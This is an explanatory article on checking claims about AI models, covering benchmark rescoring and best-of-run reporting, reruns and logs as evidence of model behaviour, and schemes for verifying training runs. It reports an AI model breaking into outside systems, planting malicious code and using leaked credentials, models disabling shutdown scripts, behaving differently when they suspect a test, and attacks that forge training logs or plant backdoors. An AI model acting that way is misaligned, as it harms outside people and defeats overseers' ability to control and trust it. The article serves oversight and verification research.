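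Correcting a few wrong entries in an answer key can change the outcome of a comparison. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) scored the same outputs from two language-processing methods against an original answer key and a revised one. On the measure they studied, one method was clearly ahead under the original key, while the other scored higher under the revised key by a margin too small to count as a lead. If testers save every output, they can apply a corrected key by rescoring, which costs far less than running the model again.

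### Rerunning until the score improves

Noise also makes it easy for developers to cheat. Suppose a model's scores vary from run to run around an average of 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result will report about 82.3 per cent on average, and one who runs it 20 times will report about 83.7, without fabricating any results. An outsider who repeats the test once will probably get something near 80, but on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. Accepting gaps of that size avoids false accusations against honest developers, but it also lets this practice go undetected.

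The stopping rule of a ballot-polling audit accounts for repeated looks at the evidence, but readers of a published score can't account for repeated runs unless the developer reveals how many there were. OpenAI discloses that the scores on its Astra page are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. The draft it sent to journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, and the published page listed it as 99.9. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6 is the score at the highest setting and 99.9 the score two settings lower. More reasoning would normally help, so part of the extra 1.3 points is probably luck.

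Selective checking can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's low score puzzled it, and found a real problem. A developer has less reason to look for bugs after a surprisingly high score. If it investigates only disappointing results, nearly all its corrections will raise scores, even if each one is justified.

Critics can understate a model's ability by stopping at the first harness in which it does badly. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 69 per cent on MMLU with general-purpose prompts, while OpenAI's figures range from 80 to 85 per cent. The SWE-bench leaderboard listed gpt-oss-120b at 26 per cent, 36 points below OpenAI's figure, and anyone who relied on it could have accused OpenAI of inventing the difference.

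## Can running a model again settle a claim about its behaviour?

A benchmark score averages a model's results over many questions, but people also argue about a model's single actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how it submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

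The claim that Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in July needs different evidence from the claim that it tends to do such things. Only records from the time can settle whether the attack happened. For a model, the main record is the log (or transcript) of everything it received, wrote and did, which serves the same purpose as the stored ballots in an election. If AISI repeated the test 1,000 times and saw no attack, the July attack would still have happened.

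Reruns provide evidence about the second claim. AISI ran the original test 43 times, and in nine of those runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If we treat the 43 runs as a random sample, the true rate in that test could be from about 11 to 35 per cent, and more runs would narrow that range.

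### How many runs it takes to find a rare behaviour

If a model does something in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it. The tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

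The same formula shows what a tester can conclude when a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 runs. A behaviour with a rate of 0.3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing, so the tester can't confidently rule out rates below 0.3 per cent. (The usual shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the number of runs.) If people have a million conversations a day with the model, a behaviour with a rate of 0.3 per cent would occur in about 3,000 of them.

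Ballot auditors use almost the same arithmetic, but they draw their sample from the ballots cast. An AI tester usually invents the prompts, so the result applies only to prompts like those. If a model always misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, a tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the problem. Running 1,000 different prompts, also picked at random, once each reduces that chance to 37 per cent with the same number of runs.

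Small grading errors also matter more when a behaviour is rare. Testers often have another AI model read the transcripts. If the behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the runs without it, the grader will produce about as many false positives as true ones. A person therefore has to read the flagged transcripts before anyone quotes a rate.

### Palisade, Google DeepMind and the shutdown script

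In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported that some models resisted being shut down. Its researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In an early set of tests, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. At that rate, someone who repeated the test only 20 times would have almost a one in four chance of seeing no resistance.

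Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported Palisade's suggestion that models might be developing a "survival drive". Researchers at Google DeepMind reran Palisade's experiment with their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why it resisted shutdown. The model resisted in their runs too, but its written reasoning showed it trying to finish the maths problems, which it treated as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* calls this a "misguided attempt" to complete the task.

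The researchers then changed the instructions to state that complying with a shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and Gemini, o3 and the smaller o4-mini all stopped resisting. When the researchers removed the conflict by asking the models only to shut themselves down, the models always complied, although a model that wanted to stay running should have resisted then too.

Palisade answered that unclear instructions couldn't fully explain the resistance. It tried several increasingly firm wordings, including one that put allowing the shutdown above every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per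 cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message) than in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's rerun confirmed what Palisade had seen and undermined one explanation for it, at least for Gemini, but it didn't show that ambiguous instructions explain every case. A model may disable the script so that it can finish its task, yet give way when told clearly enough to stop. On that reading, Gemini still has the tendency, but it is weak enough for a clear instruction to override. The 97 per cent figure is hard to explain by ambiguity, but it isn't evidence of a wish to survive either, and Palisade itself attributes the behaviour to incomplete tasks in the title of its paper. By 2026 the two groups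 disagreed more about how reliably a clear instruction would stop the models than about what drove them.

### When the model or its instructions have changed

Google DeepMind could repeat Palisade's test because Palisade had described its prompts and the models were still available, but often the original model is no longer available. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. Within days OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Anyone who tested ChatGPT the following week was testing a different model, so a balanced answer would not have shown that the complaints were false.

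A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt early that morning. It reversed the change and started publishing Grok's prompts. A rerun on 16 May would have used the same model but would probably not have reproduced the problem.

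In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had brought back old instructions and was active for 16 hours. To find out which instructions were responsible, the company ran the bot repeatedly with different lines removed. This was a good use of a rerun, because the posts were public and only their cause was in question. But outsiders couldn't check xAI's diagnosis, because only xAI had the complete instructions, the surrounding software and the record of who had changed them. If Grok had made the same remarks in private chats, outsiders would have had only screenshots, which are easy to fake.

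### When the model suspects a test

Even with the same model and the same instructions, a rerun may produce different behaviour if the model infers that it may be in a test. AISI met this problem when it investigated the July attack. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 cybersecurity exercises in which an AI program simulated the internet, so no real person could be harmed. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own simulated exercises and counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. The table compares the Claude models that both groups tested.

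| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both groups found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst, so the July attack was not just chance. Both also found that the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, but the two groups' figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour. These rates depend on the scenarios and scoring as well as the model, so they don't show how often the model would attack people in ordinary use.

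A model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake can make it behave better or worse than it otherwise would. A model that concludes its targets are fake may attack when it would have held back in reality. In Anthropic's exercises, every model that caused severe harm had first correctly described some part of its surroundings as fake. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's runs, but in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

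A model that detects that its conduct is being graded may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at detecting the test. When the newer models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. This is some evidence of real improvement, but a model behaving well only to pass the test would write the same thing.

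Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct for the bias in the results.

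Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose rules for what testers may still conclude. They write *P*_T for the rate of a behaviour in contexts that resemble a test and *P*_D for its rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The evaluation differential is the gap between them:

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D

How much a gap matters depends on the claim that somebody wants to draw from the test.

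| Claim | What survives if the gap is not zero |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | The claim stands for the conditions of the test |
| "The model does this 5 per cent of the time" | At most an upper or lower limit on the rate in use, if the direction of the gap is known |
| "The rate in use is below 10 per cent" | Possibly nothing, since the truth may be the reverse |
| Any claim about use, where nobody can measure the gap | No verdict until somebody finds more evidence |

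Suppose a model schemes against its developer in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer wants to claim that the rate in ordinary use is below 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then ED = −0.20 and *P*_D = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25. The rate in ordinary use would be two and a half times the limit, even though the test result was well below it.

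More runs do not by themselves reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, one that shows a behaviour every time in tests and never in use, and another that shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of the two settings, both models score 50 per cent, however many runs are included. Similarly, 1,000 reruns in which a behaviour never appears limit its rate to about 0.3 per cent, but only in situations that the model does not distinguish from those reruns.

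The rules are sound, but someone still has to estimate the 20-point gap. Experiments can show its direction. When researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it acted covertly more often. Measuring the size of the gap requires tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and AISI and Anthropic both had trouble building those. The alternative is to read logs of what the model did outside tests.

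### What Anthropic's logs could and couldn't show

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises like AISI's. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The log records each of these steps in order, and rerunning the model could not have established that they happened.

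The log also contained the model's reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took this largely at face value in its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A log is good evidence of what a model wrote, but much weaker evidence of why it acted as it did.

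To help test the explanation, Anthropic's researchers reran the model, showing each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a fresh copy without the rest of the log. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its ongoing task had biased its reading.

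The researchers also restarted the model from points inside the log, changing one thing at a time in what it had just seen, to identify causes that reading the log could not reveal. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real, but no less likely to carry on. When told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when inserted immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when inserted three turns earlier.

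In another incident, reruns made the original record less reassuring. An unnamed research model had broken into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the reasoning that kept it going once would do so every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

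These conclusions depend on records held by Anthropic, whose model was at fault. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a batch that the company found only in August, while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The omission looks like an honest mistake, since the company corrected it publicly. But an outsider would have had no way to discover the fourth incident in July.

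Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. METR can check whether the company interpreted the logs fairly, but it is harder for METR to detect logs that were deleted or altered before it received them. PyPI and the security company should have their own records of the PyPI attack, which offer a partial check. In the AISI case, the institute had run the tests and held the transcripts, so the developer had no opportunity to change them. AISI had its own stake because it had deliberately left internet access on, and it also gave METR the transcripts for independent review.

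### The New York Times and OpenAI

A court has also had to deal with the difference between what a model did once and what it tends to do. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI replied that the Times had paid somebody to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, using prompts that contained parts of the articles, to get such "highly anomalous results". A lawyer for the Times answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

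OpenAI's reply dealt mainly with how often ordinary users would see such text, and much less with whether the 100 outputs were genuine. Repeating the newspaper's prompts couldn't settle how often users would see it. OpenAI had already promised to fix what it called a bug, so if the passages no longer appeared, that might only show that the fix had worked. If they did appear, that would show what the model did when somebody fed it pieces of an article, which OpenAI said normal users don't do.

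In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and that its users expected privacy. Wang held that the logs were relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manufactured its evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

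A sample of that size can detect very rare events. If nobody found a copied passage in 20 million randomly chosen conversations, the rate would probably be below about one in 7 million. The conversations also come from real use, so there is no concern that the model recognised it was being tested. But OpenAI held the records and prepared the sample, which covers conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Most of the chats that users deleted in that period were gone before the court ordered OpenAI to keep them. The news publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

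## How can a training run be checked without repeating all of it?

A developer might claim that it trained a model only on licensed texts, that the run stayed below a legal limit on computing power, or that nobody secretly added data. To check such a claim, a verifier has to examine the training itself, because logs of conversations can show what the model did but not how the developer made it.

A training run starts with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. It then adjusts the weights slightly. A long run may have a million steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced.

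### Why a full repeat is a poor check

Repeating the whole run takes as much computation as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government checking every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

Even repeating the whole run might not tell the verifier much, because two runs that begin with different random weights end with different weights, and both can be valid. Sharing the random seed helps, but it doesn't remove the rounding differences between chips, which grow because every step builds on the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same seed and settings that force deterministic arithmetic. Runs on the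 same type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged.

Comparing test scores instead of weights would take less work, but it misses targeted tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) picked ten examples. For each one, they altered 100 steps of a 10,000-step run to push the model towards a wrong answer. All ten attacks succeeded, yet an image classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

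A verifier can reproduce a short stretch of training much more closely than a whole run. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state at one moment of a run. A verifier who loads a checkpoint and uses the same batches in the same order can repeat the next 50 steps and end very close to the developer's weights, because the rounding differences have had little time to grow. In most proposals for checking training, the developer therefore saves checkpoints and the verifier repeats some of the segments between them.

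### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model. If somebody steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real developer needs evidence of having done the work. During training, the developer logs a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings and the examples used in each batch. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones. The segment passes if the distance is below a fixed tolerance.

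The verifier could save effort by repeating only the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data), on the theory that forged logs would contain suspiciously big jumps. The scheme also relied on the claim that a thief who had only the finished model could not produce a valid log with less computation than training takes. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as working forwards.

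A forger can also produce a valid log without working backwards. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that do this with much less computation than honest training. In one version, the forger chooses some starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen model, and places fake checkpoints along the line. If the line is 10 units long and the tolerance is 0.1, dividing it into 200 equal gaps puts each checkpoint 0.05 from the next. The forger then alters the training examples so that training on them hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay almost where they started, which is within 0.1 of the next fake checkpoint, so the segment passes.

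Congyu Fang and the seven researchers who proposed the original scheme then examined the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it worked only with lenient settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10 per cent. It failed when they reduced both numbers tenfold. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

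Their attacks exploited two weaknesses. The noise in honest runs varies during training, so a fixed tolerance that suits the noisiest steps is too loose for others. The verifier also predictably checked the largest updates, so a forger could include a few large, genuine updates for it to repeat and keep the fake ones small. Ballot auditors avoid this problem by waiting until the machines have recorded the votes, then rolling dice to choose which ballots to check. Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance proportional to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future attacks.

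### Proof-of-training-data

A log can show that a developer did a lot of computing and still be wrong about which data the developer used. Choi and colleagues therefore designed tests of whether the declared data produced the model. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier checks every segment of the training run with tests that take little compute, and repeats only the segments that look suspicious.

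| What a dishonest developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Designs convenient starting weights or examples | The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a hash of the whole dataset, so altering one example reshuffles everything |
| Invents checkpoints, or joins two runs together | The model shows no memory of data that it had supposedly just seen |
| Skips part of the declared data | Too many of the declared examples left no trace in the model |
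| Adds secret data | The weights move further than expected in that segment |

The memory tests use the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on. Its loss on an example is a measure of how badly it predicts it. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorization as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this number peaked at the first checkpoint after the model saw the data and then fell. An invented checkpoint doesn't show the peak.

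The verifier can use the same effect to estimate the most data a developer could have skipped. The verifier first measures how much *M* rose during the segment for examples that the model definitely didn't train on, and finds the level below which the lowest 10 per cent of them fall. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10 per cent of the declared examples would also fall below that level. If only 3 per cent do, the developer can have skipped at most about 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent, of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit was accurate enough to distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5 per cent of its data.

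The tests take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original run, because the verifier can use a random 1 per cent of the examples in each segment. That figure excludes repeating suspicious segments, and it holds only if running a model on an example takes a third as much computation as training on it.

Secret data are the hardest to detect, since verifiers can't test a model's memory of examples they don't have. The weights moved noticeably further when the researchers added 50 per cent more text of the same sort to a segment, or 5 per cent of a different sort. Smaller additions could go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect backdoors or small amounts of copyrighted text. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data don't exist until the run is under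 way. AI companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, so the method can't check an important part of how they train models.

Later work found weaknesses in both methods. Su and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the check and tampers with each gradient as much as the check allows, in order to change the model's answers to chosen examples. They tested the attack on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters (weights). With a simplified version of the memorization test in place, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no check. The distance test from proof-of-learning stopped the attacks when the verifier compared weights after every step, but all of them succeeded when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

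Their own method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. After repeating a segment, the verifier runs the same batch through its own final weights and the ones the developer claimed, then compares the resulting gradients one weight at a time. A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights, so OVIG checks the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, against the spread found in honest repeats on ten types of GPU. None of the attacks succeeded against it, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. When the researchers reused a tolerance with a different dataset or chip, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest segments. These are good results, but the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and proof-of-learning also looked secure until other people attacked it.

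### SciCheck, step by step

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a complete protocol for a scientist who trains a model and a colleague who verifies the run. It works like this:

1. The scientist publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, the design of the model and the training settings.
2. During training, the scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the starting checkpoint, the list of examples in each batch and the final weights.
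3. At the end of each epoch, the scientist publishes a single hash that commits to all of that epoch's records.
4. A random number that nobody could have known before the commitment selects the segments to check, ten in the experiments.
5. The scientist hands over the records of those segments, and the verifier confirms that they match the published hash.
6. The verifier repeats the 50 steps of each segment and measures how far the result is from the scientist's final weights.
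7. If every difference is within the tolerance, the segments pass.

The single hash in step 3 is a Merkle root. Suppose an epoch has eight records, A to H. The scientist hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes, then one, which is the root. A change to any record would change the root. To prove that C was among the records, the scientist reveals C, the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The verifier can recalculate the root from these without seeing the other seven records. With a million records, the scientist would reveal 20 hashes instead of three, so the proof stays short even for a very long run.

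For step 6, let *w* be the weights at the start of the segment, *w*′ the final weights that the scientist committed to, and *ŵ* the final weights that the verifier gets. The error is

*e* = distance from *ŵ* to *w*′ ÷ distance from *ŵ* to *w*

If the verifier's weights moved 2 units and ended 0.001 units from the scientist's, the error is 0.0005. If the scientist skipped the segment and submitted the same weights for its start and end, *w*′ equals *w* and the error is exactly 1.

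Dividing by the distance moved should also defeat the forger who places fake checkpoints along a straight line. Training on the altered examples hardly moves the weights, so the error would be a small number divided by a much smaller one, giving a result far above 1. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this attack or any other forgery designed to pass a repeat.

To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint, repeats some of its segments, and multiplies the largest error by ten. The reference run also provides typical gradient statistics, which the verifier compares with those the scientist reports. This comparison caught runs with many gradient signs reversed, but it couldn't detect fabricated training with statistics copied from a genuine part of the run. The detectors scored a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent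 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three types of small neural network in 1,620 runs. The protocol rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted training labels, because that tampering affected every segment. It rejected no honest runs of two network types and 4.4 per cent of honest runs of the third. When the scientist fabricated only the last part of a run, whether the protocol rejected it depended on the size of that part.

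| Share of the run fabricated | Most that should pass ten checks, by the formula below | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49%, depending on the network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent was mostly bad luck, since in 21 of those 22 runs none of the ten segments the verifier drew came from the fabricated part. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment. The scientist had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, but the resulting error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. Image networks of that type don't repeat exactly on a GPU, and their tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At a tolerance of 0.84, the committed weights can pass even if they are wrong by most of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

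The largest of these networks had about 500,000 parameters. The GPT-2 model in the experiments by Choi and colleagues had 124 million, and it was small even then. SciCheck also doesn't save computation when a verifier has only one run to check. The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the reference run is a full training run. Repeating the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier with many runs to check under one blueprint could reuse the reference run, which would sharply reduce the computation per run.

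The researchers did not build the public ledger for the commitments, and they drew the segments at the start of each run instead of after a commitment. The timing would matter in real use. If the verifier announced the selected segments one epoch at a time, a scientist could safely fabricate the rest of the run once all ten were known. The protocol also doesn't yet require the end of one segment to match the start of the next, so a scientist could commit to an honest run and then submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the committed hashes would fix this. OVIG already has such a rule, which ties the chain of checkpoints to the declared starting model and the finished one.

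### How many segments to check

If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* random ones, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The reasoning is the same as for finding a rare behaviour by repeated runs. With 10 per cent fabricated and ten checks, the forger escapes with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. The verifier can also turn the formula round to find the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection:

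*k* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *s*)

That gives 29 checks if 10 per cent of the segments are fabricated, 59 checks for 5 per cent, and 299 checks for 1 per cent. As with ballots, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. Making 299 checks means repeating about 3 per cent of the training in a run with 10,000 segments, or 0.03 per cent in a run with a million.

These numbers are encouraging if the worry is that a developer skipped a large part of the work, but much less so if somebody altered a single segment out of 10,000. A verifier who checks 299 segments has about a 3 per cent chance of picking the altered one. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 of the 10,000 segments.

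### Training has no margin

An election audit can safely miss a single altered ballot, because any error that overcomes the margin and changes the winner is big enough to find in the sample.

Training offers no such guarantee, because a very small change to the data can matter. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that they had planted a backdoor in language models by adding about 250 malicious documents to the training data. The same number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much data. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish when the input contained a certain phrase.

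Whether a spot-check would find 250 secret documents depends on how widely the attacker spreads them. If they are spread over 250 of 10,000 segments, 2.5 per cent of the segments differ from the declared run, and 299 checks would include at least one of these more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows this would pack the documents into as few segments as possible while keeping the backdoor working. A check would also detect an altered segment only if the effect on the weights exceeded the tolerance.

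An attacker might also leave the malicious documents in the declared dataset. Every repeated segment would then match, because the verifier would be training on the same documents. This is another common-mode failure. Repeating even the whole run would not reveal it, so someone would have to find the documents by inspecting the data.

Su and colleagues try to make up for the low chance of catching a cheat with a financial penalty. The company that does the training pays a deposit, and loses it if a randomly selected segment fails the check. In their example, a committee of five checks 5 per cent of a million-step run, which adds 14.3 per cent to the cost of computing. A deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the committee checks only 1 per cent, the deposit has to rise to about $2,436, because a cheat is less likely to lose it.

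This is a sensible way to deter a company that wants to save money by skipping work. It requires a rough estimate of how much the company could gain, and the gain from a hidden backdoor could be far larger than any deposit. Someone who altered one segment would also have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the deposit.

### Finding the one step in dispute

Suppose instead that two parties each carry out the whole run and end with different weights. At least one of them must have made a mistake or cheated. A judge can use a method called bisection to find out where in the run this happened, without repeating all of it.

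Both parties first publish Merkle roots that commit them to their checkpoints. The judge then compares the hashes of their checkpoints at step 500,000 of a million. If the hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half of the run, and otherwise they diverged in the first. The judge repeats the comparison at the middle of that half, and so on, halving the interval each time. Because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step. The parties agree on the weights before that step and disagree on the weights after it, so the judge repeats the step to see who is right.

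Bisection finds even the smallest alteration to a run, because one changed step changes the final weights and therefore their hash. The search doesn't depend on sampling the altered step by chance. However, an honest party has to repeat the whole run first, so only the judge avoids that work. Honest runs must also match bit for bit, or their hashes will differ.

Srivastava and colleagues achieved this exact match between different types of GPU. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result of each operation, which usually removes the small differences between chips. Rounding doesn't remove them when the two results fall on opposite sides of the point where rounding changes direction. If the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records in a log that this number was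 rounded down, and the auditor rounds it down too.

With this method, the researchers trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and continued the training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The final weights were identical for every pairing of the three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or 20 terabytes for a million steps. Almost all of the log was unnecessary because the auditor needed to correct only about 20 numbers per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

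A dishonest developer could choose the rounding directions to influence the result. The effect would probably be tiny, because the auditor follows the log only for numbers close to the boundary and still uses the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a determined attacker might do by choosing those directions.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order, much as the batch-invariant kernels for running models do. Most of the team works for Gensyn, a company that wants to let customers buy AI training from computers run by strangers. A customer gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power settles the dispute in two stages:

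1. The referee compares a whole series of checkpoints in each round instead of only the middle one. With 100 checkpoints per round, a million steps take three rounds. The providers don't save every step during training, so they have to repeat the disputed part to produce the finer checkpoints, but this comes to less than 1.1 per cent of the run.
2. Within the disputed step, the referee compares hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee then repeats only the first operation on which the providers disagree.

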